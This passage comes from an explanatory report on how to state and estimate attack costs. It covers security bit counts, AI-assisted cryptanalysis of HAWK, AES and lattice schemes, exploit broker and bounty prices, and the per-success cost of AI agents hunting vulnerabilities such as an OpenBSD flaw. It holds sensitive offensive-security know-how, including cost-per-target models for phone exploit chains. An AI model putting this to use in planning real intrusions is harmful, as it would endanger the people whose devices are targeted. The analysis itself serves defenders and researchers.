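Longer keys can make up for either kind of loss, but they could not protect SIKE, a key-agreement scheme that reached a late stage of an earlier NIST process. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used a theorem from 1997 to attack it. They broke the smallest version, which was supposed to be as hard to break as AES-128, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. The attack's running time grows so slowly with the key length that no practical key would have been long enough. SIKE's bit count had been calculated correctly from the attacks known at the time.

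### Judging how far a figure may fall

The most common argument for trusting a figure is that the scheme has survived years of scrutiny. AES has been a standard since 2001 and has probably received more attention than any other cipher. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years, but the model found in 60 hours what the reviewers had missed. The number of years doesn't show how many people were looking, or how hard. Green thinks even RSA has never had enough analysts for anyone to be certain that no better attack exists.

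Money spent on failed attacks would be a better unit than years. Anthropic spent about $100,000 on each of its two main results, in which Mythos reduced the security of HAWK-256 by 26 bits and that of a weakened AES by 8 to 10 bits. The security of the full AES was unchanged. The comparison is rough because the targets differ in kind, but it is more informative about the two designs than their ages are.

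For a cipher built from rounds, analysts can also compare the number of rounds that attacks reach with the number in use. The difference is the cipher's security margin, the room attacks have to improve before they threaten the full cipher. The table shows Mythos's results on three ciphers. LEA is a cipher for low-power devices, and Serpent is an older cipher with unusually many rounds.

| Cipher | Rounds in use | Rounds attacked | Earlier attack on that many rounds | Mythos's attack |
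|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 7 | 2^105 chosen plaintexts, 200–800 times slower | 2^89 operations, 2^105 chosen plaintexts |
| LEA | 24 | 13 | 2^98 plaintext pairs, 2^86 work | Under 2^30 plaintexts, under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 32 | 6 | More than 2^70 plaintext pairs, 2^90 decryptions | Practical |

The LEA result shows that a margin measured in rounds can miss a major improvement in an attack. An attack on 13 rounds went from purely theoretical to practical on a desktop computer, yet the number of rounds attacked stayed at 13. A margin should therefore specify whether it counts only attacks that someone can run or also theoretical ones. If theoretical attacks count, AES-128 has a margin of three rounds. That would be small if each improvement reached one more round, but the margin has not shrunk since 2013, when cryptanalysts could already attack seven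 of the ten rounds.

The kind of mathematics also matters. Designers of ciphers like AES can make the scrambling as messy as they want. Public-key systems need a problem that is hard for everyone except the person with the private key, and Green points out that people have found only a handful of mathematical objects that provide this. These objects have a lot of structure that an attacker may be able to use. HAWK's lattice had a symmetry, and earlier work had already proved that finding one would help an attacker. An analyst should treat a conditional result like this as a warning even if nobody has met the condition.

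### The lattice results of November 2026

ML-KEM, the standard based on Kyber, and ML-DSA, NIST's signature standard, also use structured lattices. According to the Kyber team's security analysis, which Bernstein quoted on his cr.yp.to blog in June 2026, the best known attacks do not use that structure. The estimates for Kyber-512 therefore treat the lattice as unstructured.

On 30 November, Anthropic released four lattice papers that an unreleased version of Claude had helped it produce. One contains a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure found in some lattices. The other three support the security of unstructured lattices, which give an attacker less to exploit but result in slower systems with longer keys. Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system.

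CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers who had seen the results two weeks earlier, gives the running time of the quantum attack as roughly

n^(poly(k) × log n),

where n is the size of each structured block, k is the number of blocks, and poly(k) is some polynomial that the formula leaves open. ML-KEM-512 has two blocks of size 256. If poly(k) were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the attack would cost 256^8, or 2^64, which would be a disaster. The panel estimates that the real cost is far above 2^1000 quantum operations, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. The parts that the formula leaves out therefore add more than 900 to the exponent. The best earlier attacks on ML-KEM-512 cost around 2^137 bit operations if memory is free, so the new one is vastly worse.

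With poly(k) still set to 1, doubling the block size from 256 to 512 raises the exponent in the formula only from 64 to 81, while under an ordinary exponential attack the exponent would double. Larger blocks would therefore strengthen the standards much less than expected. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead reach their higher security levels by adding blocks of the same size, which makes this attack take much more work.

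CIRG expects other researchers to improve the attack soon and leaves open whether the improvements will reach the sizes in use. It also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time and build on OpenAI's refutation of a well-known assumption in complexity theory. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that Anthropic said its results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, though it still ranks ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms.

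The panel recommended that users continue moving to the new standards, at the highest security level each application can support. It also encouraged hybrids, which combine two schemes with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker has to break both. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, typically in a hybrid with an older algorithm. Reading hybrid traffic takes at least as much work as breaking the stronger of the two schemes, so a collapse like SIKE's would do users little harm.

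### Weaknesses that remain secret

Two days after the lattice papers, the White House cyber office, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for fast upgrades. The NSA separately told owners of the government's most sensitive systems to move to quantum-resistant algorithms faster. Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, endorsed the guidance.

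The agencies did not name the affected algorithms. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) say it is unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice papers. That is unlikely, because the guidance tells organisations to adopt the lattice standards. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet cryptography. They also confirmed that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat, but they are moving their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*.

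The most specific reports concern P-256, a 256-bit elliptic curve that much of the internet uses and that NIST's table rates at 128 bits of security. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects them. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's choice of algorithms that an ordinary computer might be able to attack such curves faster than expected. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which can mean losing only a few bits of security. Neither the government nor the companies have confirmed this. The NSA's guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap, which would be odd advice if the agency knew of an attack on RSA that took little computation.

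This episode shows that "best known attack" is ambiguous. The 128 bits in NIST's table refer to the best published attack. At least two companies and several government agencies now know of better attacks on some algorithms, and outsiders can't tell whether these save 5 bits or 60. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA, which employs many mathematicians, knew about the weaknesses earlier. For a defender worried about states, a published bit count is an upper limit on the attacker's work, and the actual work may be lower by an unknown amount.

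### Quantum estimates for RSA-2048

The older reason to replace RSA is that a large quantum computer could factor its keys. No such machine exists, so researchers estimate how big it would have to be, and these estimates have fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that 20 million noisy qubits, the error-prone basic units of a quantum computer, could factor a 2048-bit number in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week. In February 2026 the Sydney startup Iceberg Quantum presented a design called Pinnacle, which it estimated would need fewer than 100,000 qubits.

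The estimated number of qubits fell by a factor of 200 in under seven years, but part of that drop comes from running the machine for longer. Gidney's 2025 method uses a million qubits for a week, or 168 million qubit-hours, compared with 160 million for the earlier estimate of 20 million qubits for eight hours. The total quantum work hardly changed, but the smaller machine still helps an attacker because machine size is the main obstacle. Pinnacle saves qubits through a more compact form of error correction, which requires connections between distant qubits that some kinds of hardware can't easily provide.

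NIST's estimate of 112 bits of security for RSA-2048 applies only to attacks by ordinary computers, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. An executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 to move their most important systems to quantum-resistant key agreement, until 2031 for signatures, and until 2035 to finish the whole migration.

### What the discovery of attacks costs

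If a model can find an attack for $100,000, the cost of research no longer protects a scheme that only a few specialists have studied. But someone still has to check that the attack works. Anthropic's researchers could confirm the HAWK attack by running it and checking that it recovered the key. The AES attack would take far too much computation to run. After failed early attempts, the model found it in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. Green expects checking to be the bottleneck for a while, because models produce many results that look right but aren't.

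This slows scientists more than it slows attackers, because an attacker who recovers a key knows that the method works. The effort of checking goes mainly into results that attackers cannot use yet. Defenders also have to make this effort, because they need to know that a scheme's strength has dropped long before anyone can exploit the drop.

CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. From such records, a defender could learn how much money a capable attacker has spent without success, which years of scrutiny can't show. The records would need dates, because a stronger model might succeed for less.

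### Flaws in the code

All these figures assume that programmers implemented the algorithm correctly. Before attacking the algorithms themselves, Mythos found vulnerabilities caused by programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programs use for encryption. An attacker who exploits one of these vulnerabilities doesn't have to do any of the work that the bit count measures.

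The best-known example is Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL library that became public in 2014. It let attackers read a server's memory, which could contain passwords and private keys. A 2048-bit RSA key has 112 bits of security against factoring, but whatever the key's length, an attacker who knew about Heartbleed could send the server malformed requests and hope that the replies contained the key.

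For this reason, moving to a stronger algorithm can temporarily make a system weaker. New algorithms need new code, which has had less testing than the code it replaces. Hybrids help here too, provided that a bug in one half can't expose the other half's secrets. A bug that leaks memory contents, like Heartbleed, could expose the secrets of both.

### Stating a cryptographic cost

Until July 2026, it was fair to say that HAWK-256 had 64 bits of security, although that figure left out almost everything a reader would need to interpret it. The best published attack now recovers a HAWK-256 signing key from the public key alone in about 2^52 processor cycles, or four hours on a 96-core server. Someone has run this attack, which cost about $100,000 to discover and costs around $20 to repeat. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the key size, so it doesn't threaten HAWK-512 or HAWK-1024.

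For AES-128, the statement would be that the best practical method known in December 2026 is a key search, which takes about 2^142 bit operations on ordinary computers for an even chance of success and needs only a small amount of known plaintext. Published attacks that are much faster than a key search work on at most 7 of the 10 rounds and need 2^105 chosen plaintexts. The figure is for one key and does not cover the software that uses it.

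The 128-bit figure for elliptic curves is based only on published research. At the time of writing, the government and two AI companies hold unpublished results on algorithms they have not named. NIST has said it will soon bring forward the dates by which users should abandon its older public-key standards.

It also helps to state how quickly the owner of a system could replace the algorithm if the figure fell. A website can switch in days. According to Hale's *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the NSA warns in its advisory that keys and signature checks built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update, so the owner might have to buy new equipment.

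## Reading exploit prices as evidence of attack cost

Analysts can count the steps of the best known attack on a cipher, but they have no comparable way to measure the work of finding the next software vulnerability like Heartbleed. Researchers sell exploits to governments, brokers and software makers, and some of the prices are public. A price can give a rough idea of what an attack costs if the reader knows what the buyer received.

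### Schechter's two bounds

Software buyers can't see how secure a program is, so its makers have little reason to pay for security. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed to fix this by measuring each product's cost to break, the lowest expected cost of finding and exploiting a flaw. A firm can estimate this cost by offering rewards for flaws, even in a rival's product and without the rival's consent.

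Suppose a firm offers a reward for a working exploit against a rival's product, and a tester sells the firm one for $100. A criminal could have bought the exploit from the tester for the same price, so the product's cost to break is at most $100. It is probably lower, because the tester might have accepted less.

The firm offers $250 for every new vulnerability in its own product, fixes each one that testers report, and keeps the offer open until the reports stop. Anyone who could still find a vulnerability for less than $250 would have reported it and kept the difference. The cost to break is therefore $250 or more, and the firm can advertise that its product is harder to break than its rival's, at least until the rival fixes the flaw. The dollar amounts come from *Bug Auctions* (Ozment 2004), a reply to Schechter.

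To avoid overpaying, Schechter suggested starting the reward low and raising it until someone claims it. A tester who has found a flaw can't wait long for a better price, because another tester may report it first. Schechter also wanted a trusted third party to confirm the purchase without revealing the flaw, so that the firm didn't pay for its rival's repairs.

Schechter's existing example of a lower bound was the prize of up to $200,000 that the company RSA offered for breaking its keys. But an intelligence agency that could break them would gain far more by keeping quiet, so an unclaimed prize is evidence only about people who want the money.

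### When the price is below the cost

The upper bound assumes that sellers charge at least what the exploit cost to make, but someone selling a stolen exploit can charge less. Peter Williams was an executive at Trenchant, which develops exploits for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight exploit components from the company and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. According to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), the first contract was for about $240,000. That sum had to cover only the theft and the risk of getting caught, so it puts no upper bound on the cost of discovering the flaw and building the tool.

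Williams estimated that losing two of the tools cost Trenchant $35 million. That figure probably represents revenue the company expected from several governments, not the cost of development. The court settled on $10 million for all eight, on top of an earlier $1.3 million, Zero Day later reported. Williams's contracts for the same eight tools totaled about $4 million.

Honest sellers can also sell an exploit for less than it cost them to develop if they sell it more than once. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) lists purchases by Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company whose internal emails leaked in 2015. The company paid a Russian developer between $39,000 and $45,000 for each of three Adobe Flash exploits, and the developer remained free to sell them to others. If such an exploit cost $100,000 to develop and four customers paid $45,000 each,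 the developer would make a profit of $80,000. An analyst who saw only one invoice and took the price as the development cost would underestimate that cost by more than half.

Failed searches cause a similar error. Suppose ten teams each spend $60,000 looking for a way into a phone, and one succeeds and sells its exploit for $250,000. The winner spent much less than the price, but all ten teams spent $600,000 in total. Cost to break is an expected cost, so $600,000 is the better estimate for a new team with the same odds.

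### When an unclaimed reward proves little

The lower bound holds only if people who find flaws prefer the reward to every alternative. Ozment pointed out that a maker will never hear about a flaw if its finder wants to use it, or if the black market pays more.

Brokers now pay far more for phone exploits than the maker does. In 2025 Apple doubled its top award to $2 million, for exploit chains that can do what commercial spyware does, and bonuses can raise the total above $5 million. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offers $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone chain that works without any action by the victim. A researcher who could build such a chain for $1 million would have good reason not to report it to Apple. If nobody claimed Apple's award for a year, the cost of building a chain could still be $1 million or $10 million.

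Apple also raised its rewards to $100,000 for a complete bypass of Gatekeeper, which checks programs before a Mac runs them, and to $1 million for broad unauthorised access to iCloud accounts. 9to5Mac quotes Apple's explanation that nobody had demonstrated either attack. The lack of demonstrations is evidence about the old, lower rewards. The new amounts will be evidence of attack cost only after researchers have had time to try for them, and even then a government might pay more than $1 million for access to other people's accounts.

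Finders must also be able to claim the reward. Ozment worried that makers would cheat by falsely saying they already knew about a flaw, and wanted an independent party to judge and pay the claims. In 2026 the obstacle has been the volume of reports. Apple capped the number of open reports in August because it was receiving so many AI-generated submissions (Washenko, 2026, *Apple caps bug bounty program due to deluge of AI submissions*). *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) mentions fears that credible reports will have to wait. In October Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source reward programme (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). While a programme is closed or full, a lack of claims is no evidence about the cost of finding flaws.

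Even a programme that works well may never stop receiving reports, because each payment removes only one flaw. Apple has paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, an average of roughly $44,000 each. Ozment expected a burst of reports after any complex product goes on sale, because customers use it in ways that testers did not try. A maker that promised $20,000 for every flaw might have to pay many times before it could advertise a $20,000 lower bound.

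Ozment's standard for a safe product is also very strict, because the reward must at least equal the total value of the information that the product protects for all its customers. For a phone with a billion users, a $2 million reward covers a fifth of a cent per user. Ozment thought the standard was too pessimistic in practice, because an attacker would struggle to turn all that information into money.

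### Prices by grade of evidence

The best evidence of attack cost is a completed sale whose buyer and purpose are known. In 2016 the FBI wanted to read the iPhone 5C of a gunman from an attack in San Bernardino, California. Researchers at the Australian firm Azimuth combined three exploits to get control of the phone's processor, then wrote software that tried every passcode and bypassed the feature that erases the phone after ten wrong guesses. They tested it on about a dozen phones, the FBI ran its own tests, and Azimuth received $900,000, according to 9to5Mac. One of the flaws was in code from Mozilla, which patched it about a month after the FBI unlocked the phone, according to BGR's *How The FBI Cracked The San Bernardino Shooter's iPhone*.

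The $900,000 is a sound upper bound on the cost of opening one model of phone that the attacker already has in hand, but not on the cost of breaking into a phone from another country.

Signed contracts are nearly as good evidence. In December 2023 Williams signed one for $2 million, matching a price Operation Zero had advertised three months earlier. But sellers may receive less than the contract amount. Williams's contracts were for over $4 million in total, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the forfeited proceeds at $1.3 million.

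An exploit broker's price list is an advertisement. Zerodium published the first full one in November 2015, although its chief executive joked that the first rule of the business was never to discuss prices publicly, according to Security Affairs' *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods*. A high headline price attracts sellers and costs the broker nothing until someone delivers a working exploit. List prices can also be lower than what brokers pay. SecurityWeek reported that when Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for phone exploits in 2023, its chief executive said competitors were probably paying more than their outdated lists showed.

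Bounties and contest prizes are real payments, but sellers accept that the maker will learn about the flaw and patch it, a condition no attacker would set. Pwn2Own, the best-known contest, paid over $1.2 million at its October 2026 edition, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* gives the prize for a full phone exploit chain at the 2023 edition in Toronto as $250,000. TrendAI runs the contest and buys vulnerabilities, so it knows this market firsthand, but it also has an interest in how people see it.

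Anonymous listings on criminal forums are the worst evidence of attack cost. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) describes an April listing that offered an exploit chain for a recent version of iOS at $17,000 for exclusive rights, or $900 to $3,000 without them. Crowdfense would pay about 300 times the exclusive price for a chain that worked as described, so the listed chain almost certainly did not work as described.

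| Kind of evidence | Phone exploit | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Completed sale | Unlocking a seized iPhone 5C, 2016 | $900,000 |
| Broker's offer | Operation Zero, phone exploits, 2023 | $200,000 to $20 million |
| Broker's offer | Crowdfense, iPhone chain with no action by the victim | $5 million to $7 million |
| Maker's bounty | Apple, top award before bonuses, 2025 | $2 million |
| Contest prize | Full phone chain, Toronto 2023 | $250,000 |
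| Forum listing | Full iOS chain, sole buyer, April 2026 | $17,000 |

Chinese prices are harder to find. TrendAI found an archived price list from a buyer called Nvwa, whose website has since disappeared, and says that regulatory changes have hidden most such programmes from the public. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, explains that Chinese rules now require newly discovered vulnerabilities to be reported to the industry ministry within 48 hours. A finder who has to hand over a flaw has little bargaining power, so a low Chinese price would not be strong evidence that the flaw was cheap to find.

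The most useful Chinese figures come from i-Soon, a hacking contractor whose documents leaked in 2024. It charged state customers between $10,000 and $75,000 for access to one email inbox, and about $55,000 for breaking into Vietnam's economy ministry. i-Soon charged for results, so its prices cover whatever method it used, plus labour and profit. They are more relevant than any exploit price to a defender estimating what an attack on an inbox costs.

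### What else the money buys

Ellis distinguishes a flaw, a technique that turns the flaw into a useful capability, a complete exploit chain, and access to the victim's data, which people often lump together. Each has its own buyers and prices. Even the price of a complete chain includes several things besides development cost.

Secrecy may be the largest part of an exploit's price that doesn't reflect the cost of the work. TrendAI compared contest prizes, for exploits that then get patched, with the prices that Crowdfense offers for exploits that stay secret. Crowdfense offers about 2 to 5 times as much for home routers and 20 to 40 times as much for phones. If a team will build a phone exploit chain for a $250,000 prize, most of a $5 million offer probably pays for something other than the team's work. But the comparison exaggerates the premium for secrecy, because a contest chain only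 has to work at the contest, and the winners also get publicity.

Exclusivity is related but harder to guarantee. A buyer who pays to be the only customer has to trust the seller and everyone the seller deals with. After recognising that a South Korean broker had some of the code from an earlier sale, Williams sold Operation Zero at least one more tool.

Reliability changes the price of the same exploit. In 2007 the researcher Charlie Miller tried to sell a flaw in the Linux kernel to the US government. One agency offered $80,000 on condition that it worked on a particular version of Linux, but eventually dropped the condition and paid $50,000. Another agency had offered $10,000. The highest offer was eight times the lowest, although the cost of finding the flaw was the same.

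Buyers protect themselves against patches by paying in instalments. Hacking Team paid half the price of one Flash exploit up front and a quarter in each of the next two months. Williams's last contract, for $500,000, had a first payment of $300,000 and two more of $100,000. His contracts made later payments depend on the code still working, so if the maker had patched the flaw early, the broker would have paid only $300,000. A reported price of $500,000 would then have been two-thirds too high.

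Support costs extra. Williams agreed to at least three months of support for one tool at $10,000 a month. Supporting a chain against a well-defended phone can cost far more, because every software update may break part of the chain. Ellis gives an illustrative figure of $200,000 a month and estimates that total upkeep exceeds the cost of discovery and development within 12 to 18 months. These figures imply that discovery and development cost at most $3.6 million, about half of what Crowdfense offers for its most expensive iPhone chains.

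Middlemen take a share too. Two former brokers put their commission at 15% to 17%, so when a government spends $5 million through such a broker, the developer receives about $4.25 million. Resellers can add more. NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, charged a reseller $5.5 million for a system that Ghana bought for $8 million.

The most a buyer will pay for an exploit depends on its budget and urgency. The FBI paid $900,000 for a way into the San Bernardino phone during a public legal fight with Apple, so that price reflects an unusually pressing need. Leaked budget documents show that the NSA planned to spend $25.1 million on secret purchases of vulnerabilities in 2013, which would buy only five exploit chains at today's price of $5 million each.

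Legal limits on exploit sales affect prices. Trenchant could sell only to the US government and selected allies. In February 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero's network on the same day that a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison, according to Decipher's *Former US Defense Contractor Sentenced to Jail For Selling Exploits* (2026). Researchers who want to stay within the law have fewer possible buyers, which lowers the price they can get, while a broker under sanctions has to offer more to make the risk worthwhile for sellers. Operation Zero's $20 million and Crowdfense's $7 million could therefore be offers for exploits that cost the same to develop.

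### How long an exploit lasts

The standard figures on zero-days come from a 2017 RAND study of more than 200 vulnerabilities and their exploits. The estimated average life of an exploit and its vulnerability was 6.9 years. After finding a flaw, researchers took a median of 22 days to develop a working exploit. Outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws in a collection each year.

Those 22 days don't include the search for the flaw. If a developer costs $2,000 a day, 22 days cost $44,000, so writing the exploit code can account for very little of a seven-figure price unless modern defences have made the work take many times longer. For phones they probably have, since a modern chain needs several exploits. The Android chain that earned a record $605,000 from Google in 2022 used five bugs, according to ForkLog.

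At 5.7% a year, the chance that nobody else discovers a particular flaw within five years is 0.943^5, or about 75%. This is a problem for Schechter's lower bound, because the reward scheme works best if everyone tends to find the same easy flaws first, so that fixing what testers report also removes the flaws attackers hold. Ozment makes that assumption too, but cites Eric Rescorla's argument that flaws may turn up more or less at random. If outsiders find only one in 18 of an attacker's flaws each year, a reward programme will leave most of them usable. The unclaimed reward might then be a fair lower bound on the cost of finding a new flaw, but an attacker who already holds one pays only the marginal cost of using it.

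Ellis thinks the 6.9-year figure almost certainly overstates how long an exploit lasts now. Makers update phones and browsers every few weeks, and AI models that search code at low cost should make rediscovery more common. Using an exploit also shortens its life. In Google's tracker of zero-days seen in real attacks, the median time between a public attack and the patch is about 15 days.

The cost of continuous access depends greatly on how long an exploit chain lasts. A $5 million chain that lasts 6.9 years costs about $725,000 a year. If chains last three months, the attacker has to spend $20 million a year.

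### From a $5 million offer to a cost per target

Crowdfense offers $5 million for an Android exploit chain that requires no action by the victim. If an attacker can buy one at that price, the cost per target is $5 million when the chain is used on one phone, $500,000 on ten, and $10,000 on 500. Schechter likewise noted in a footnote that a system that costs $1,000 to break protects $100 only if the attacker can't repeat the theft ten or more times.

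These figures assume that the chain survives every use. In reality, each use carries some risk that the victim or a security firm notices and the maker patches the flaw. Let P be the price of a chain, n the number of targets and q the chance of losing the chain at each use. If the attacker replaces each lost chain at the same price, the average cost per target is

P × (1 + (n − 1) × q) / n.

With a 1% risk per use, 500 targets require about six chains, which cost $30 million, or $60,000 per target. Adding more targets lowers the cost per target, but never below P × q, which is $50,000 here. The result depends heavily on the assumed 1% risk. With a 0.1% risk, 500 targets cost $15,000 each.

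A government can also rent spyware. In 2016, according to a leaked price list, NSO charged $500,000 for installation, $650,000 for ten iPhones or Android phones, and $800,000 for another hundred, or $8,000 each. The last column of the table uses these prices, on the assumption that further phones cost the same $8,000.

| Targets | Chain survives every use | 1% chance of losing it at each use | Renting at NSO's 2016 prices |
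|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $1,150,000 |
| 10 | $500,000 | $545,000 | $115,000 |
| 500 | $10,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 |

For either one target or ten, renting costs less than a quarter as much as buying, because NSO spreads the cost of its chains over many customers. NSO's price also covers the software that copies data from the phone. The buyer of a chain has to provide that software, along with servers and staff. The comparison is imperfect because exploits were cheaper in 2016.

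Sharing such a chain further lowers each attacker's cost. *The Proliferation of DarkSword* describes an iPhone exploit chain that Google's threat analysts have seen several surveillance companies and suspected state groups use since November 2025, against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. If five groups split the price of a $5 million chain equally, each would pay $1 million, and a group with ten targets would pay $100,000 per target.

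At $10,000 to $60,000 per target, attacking a phone costs more than the attacker would gain from most owners, but less than the gain from someone like a foreign minister.

### Errors to look for in a quoted price

Someone who quotes an exploit price to show that a product is secure, or that it isn't, may have made one of these mistakes.

- Comparing payments for one thing with offers for another. Operation Zero advertised up to $20 million and Williams received $1.3 million for eight components, or about $162,000 each. Both Ellis and *Confirmed Historical Prices* treat this as evidence that real prices are a small fraction of advertised ones. But the $20 million was for the most valuable phone exploits, and nothing public shows that Williams sold one. The contracts averaged $500,000 per component, and the only one that can be compared with an advertised price matched it.
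- Reading a higher price as better security. Zerodium offered $500,000 for a remote iPhone attack in 2015 and Crowdfense up to $7 million in 2024, a 14-fold increase. Stronger defences probably explain part of it, since one flaw is seldom enough to take over a modern phone. But prices also rise when more governments want to buy, even if exploits are no harder to make.
- Ignoring the end point. For an attack over the network with no action by the victim, Apple pays up to $2 million if the attacker reaches the kernel, the core of the operating system, and up to $350,000 for an attack that stops at ordinary programs. Someone who compares the first figure with another maker's price for the second will conclude that Apple's phones are almost six times as hard to attack.
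- Quoting the price of the hardest way in. Crowdfense lists $5 million for an Android chain but $100,000 for an attack that takes over a Cisco or Fortinet firewall, which can lead straight into a company's network. Many intruders buy no exploit at all. The security firm Mandiant found that stolen credentials were the way in for 16% of the break-ins it investigated for its 2025 report, against 33% for exploits.
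- Applying a zero-day price to people who don't update. In November 2026 Markovic reported in *Russian hackers target iOS and Android users with n-day exploits* (2026) that the Russian state group APT29 had attacked unpatched phones through compromised websites. Such a group doesn't have to pay $5 million for each chain, because the flaws are already public. Businesses are exposed in the same way. The maker of Ivanti Connect Secure, which gives remote workers access to company networks, patched a serious flaw in February 2025, and a group of hackers began exploiting it about a month later on systems whose owners hadn't installed the patch.

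## Measuring what AI models spend to find and build exploits

The price of an exploit includes secrecy, support and the seller's profit, so it is a poor measure of the work the exploit took. AI agents allow a more direct measurement. An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, reading code, running programs and reacting to the results. A researcher can run an agent a thousand times on the same target, add up the cost of the tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) and count the successful runs. Human experts can't repeat a task independently in this way because they remember their earlier attempts.

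### Cost per success

If an average run costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost per success is

c / p,

and the chance of at least one success in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

*When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a security lab that tests AI models for their developers, argues that evaluators should publish the average cost per success alongside the success rate. In one of its challenges, the agent had to exploit a badly used encryption scheme. Only 1.7% of runs succeeded, but a run cost $3.81 on average, so a success cost about $224.

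A budget of $224 pays for 59 runs, and the second formula gives a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. For a 95% chance, the attacker needs 175 runs, or about $670.

In a harder challenge, the agent had to move through a network and exploit a recently patched flaw. Runs cost $40.18 on average and 4.16% of them succeeded, so each success cost about $965. The successful runs averaged only $7.15, because an agent stops when it reaches the goal, while a failing one continues until it hits the evaluator's limit. Using the $7.15 figure as the cost of the attack would understate it by a factor of 135.

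Both formulas assume that p is the same in every run. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found the HAWK attack, 50 attempts at crashing Firefox's JavaScript engine through each of 18 known flaws. It succeeded every time on seven and less consistently on the rest. Using an average success rate for such different targets can give badly wrong predictions. If an agent always defeats ten targets and never defeats ten others, its average success rate is 50%, and the second formula gives a near-certain chance of success within ten attempts at any one target, even though a thousand attempts would fail on half of them.

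The evaluator's spending limit for each run also affects the result, and a low limit can overstate what a success costs. Suppose runs that stop at $10 succeed 1% of the time and runs that stop at $100 succeed 25% of the time. The expected cost per success is $1,000 with the lower limit and $400 with the higher one, so a careful attacker would choose the higher limit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular found that recent models can make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

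When all n runs fail, c/p has no value, but the total spent still sets a rough lower bound on the expected cost per success. If the true success rate were above 3/n, the chance of n failures in a row would be under 5%, so that cost is probably more than a third of the total spent. A task still unsolved after $10,000 probably costs at least $3,300 per success, while one abandoned after $2 might cost less than a dollar.

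### A crash in OpenBSD for under $20,000

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for zero-days in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in many firewalls. Mythos Preview first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw. Copies of the model then searched for flaws, starting with the most promising files. Each copy ran on an isolated computer with the source code and a short instruction to find a vulnerability. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

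A thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash an OpenBSD machine over the network. The runs also produced several dozen lesser findings.

The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which of the thousand runs would find it. The discovery therefore cost the full $20,000. Anthropic has published an explanation of the flaw, so anyone who now wants to use it against an unpatched machine pays almost nothing to find it.

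One success in a thousand runs is also very weak evidence of what the next such flaw would cost. If the critical flaw counts as the only success and the average run costs $20, the simple estimate is $20,000 per flaw, but the true success rate could be very different.

- If the true rate were one in 39,500, a thousand runs would produce a success only 2.5% of the time. Anthropic would have been very lucky, and a critical flaw would really cost about $790,000.
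- If the true rate were one in 180, a thousand runs would produce five or six successes on average, and one or none only 2.5% of the time. Anthropic would have been very unlucky, and a critical flaw would really cost about $3,600.

These are the ends of a 95% confidence interval, and the upper end is 220 times the lower. The lesser findings allow a much tighter estimate. If "several dozen" means 40, each finding cost about $500, with an interval of roughly $370 to $700.

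The interval accounts only for chance variation within the thousand runs. Carlini and colleagues chose OpenBSD as one of three especially interesting cases, and projects picked because the search went well will tend to look cheaper to attack than typical ones. Averaging over every project Anthropic searched would avoid this bias.

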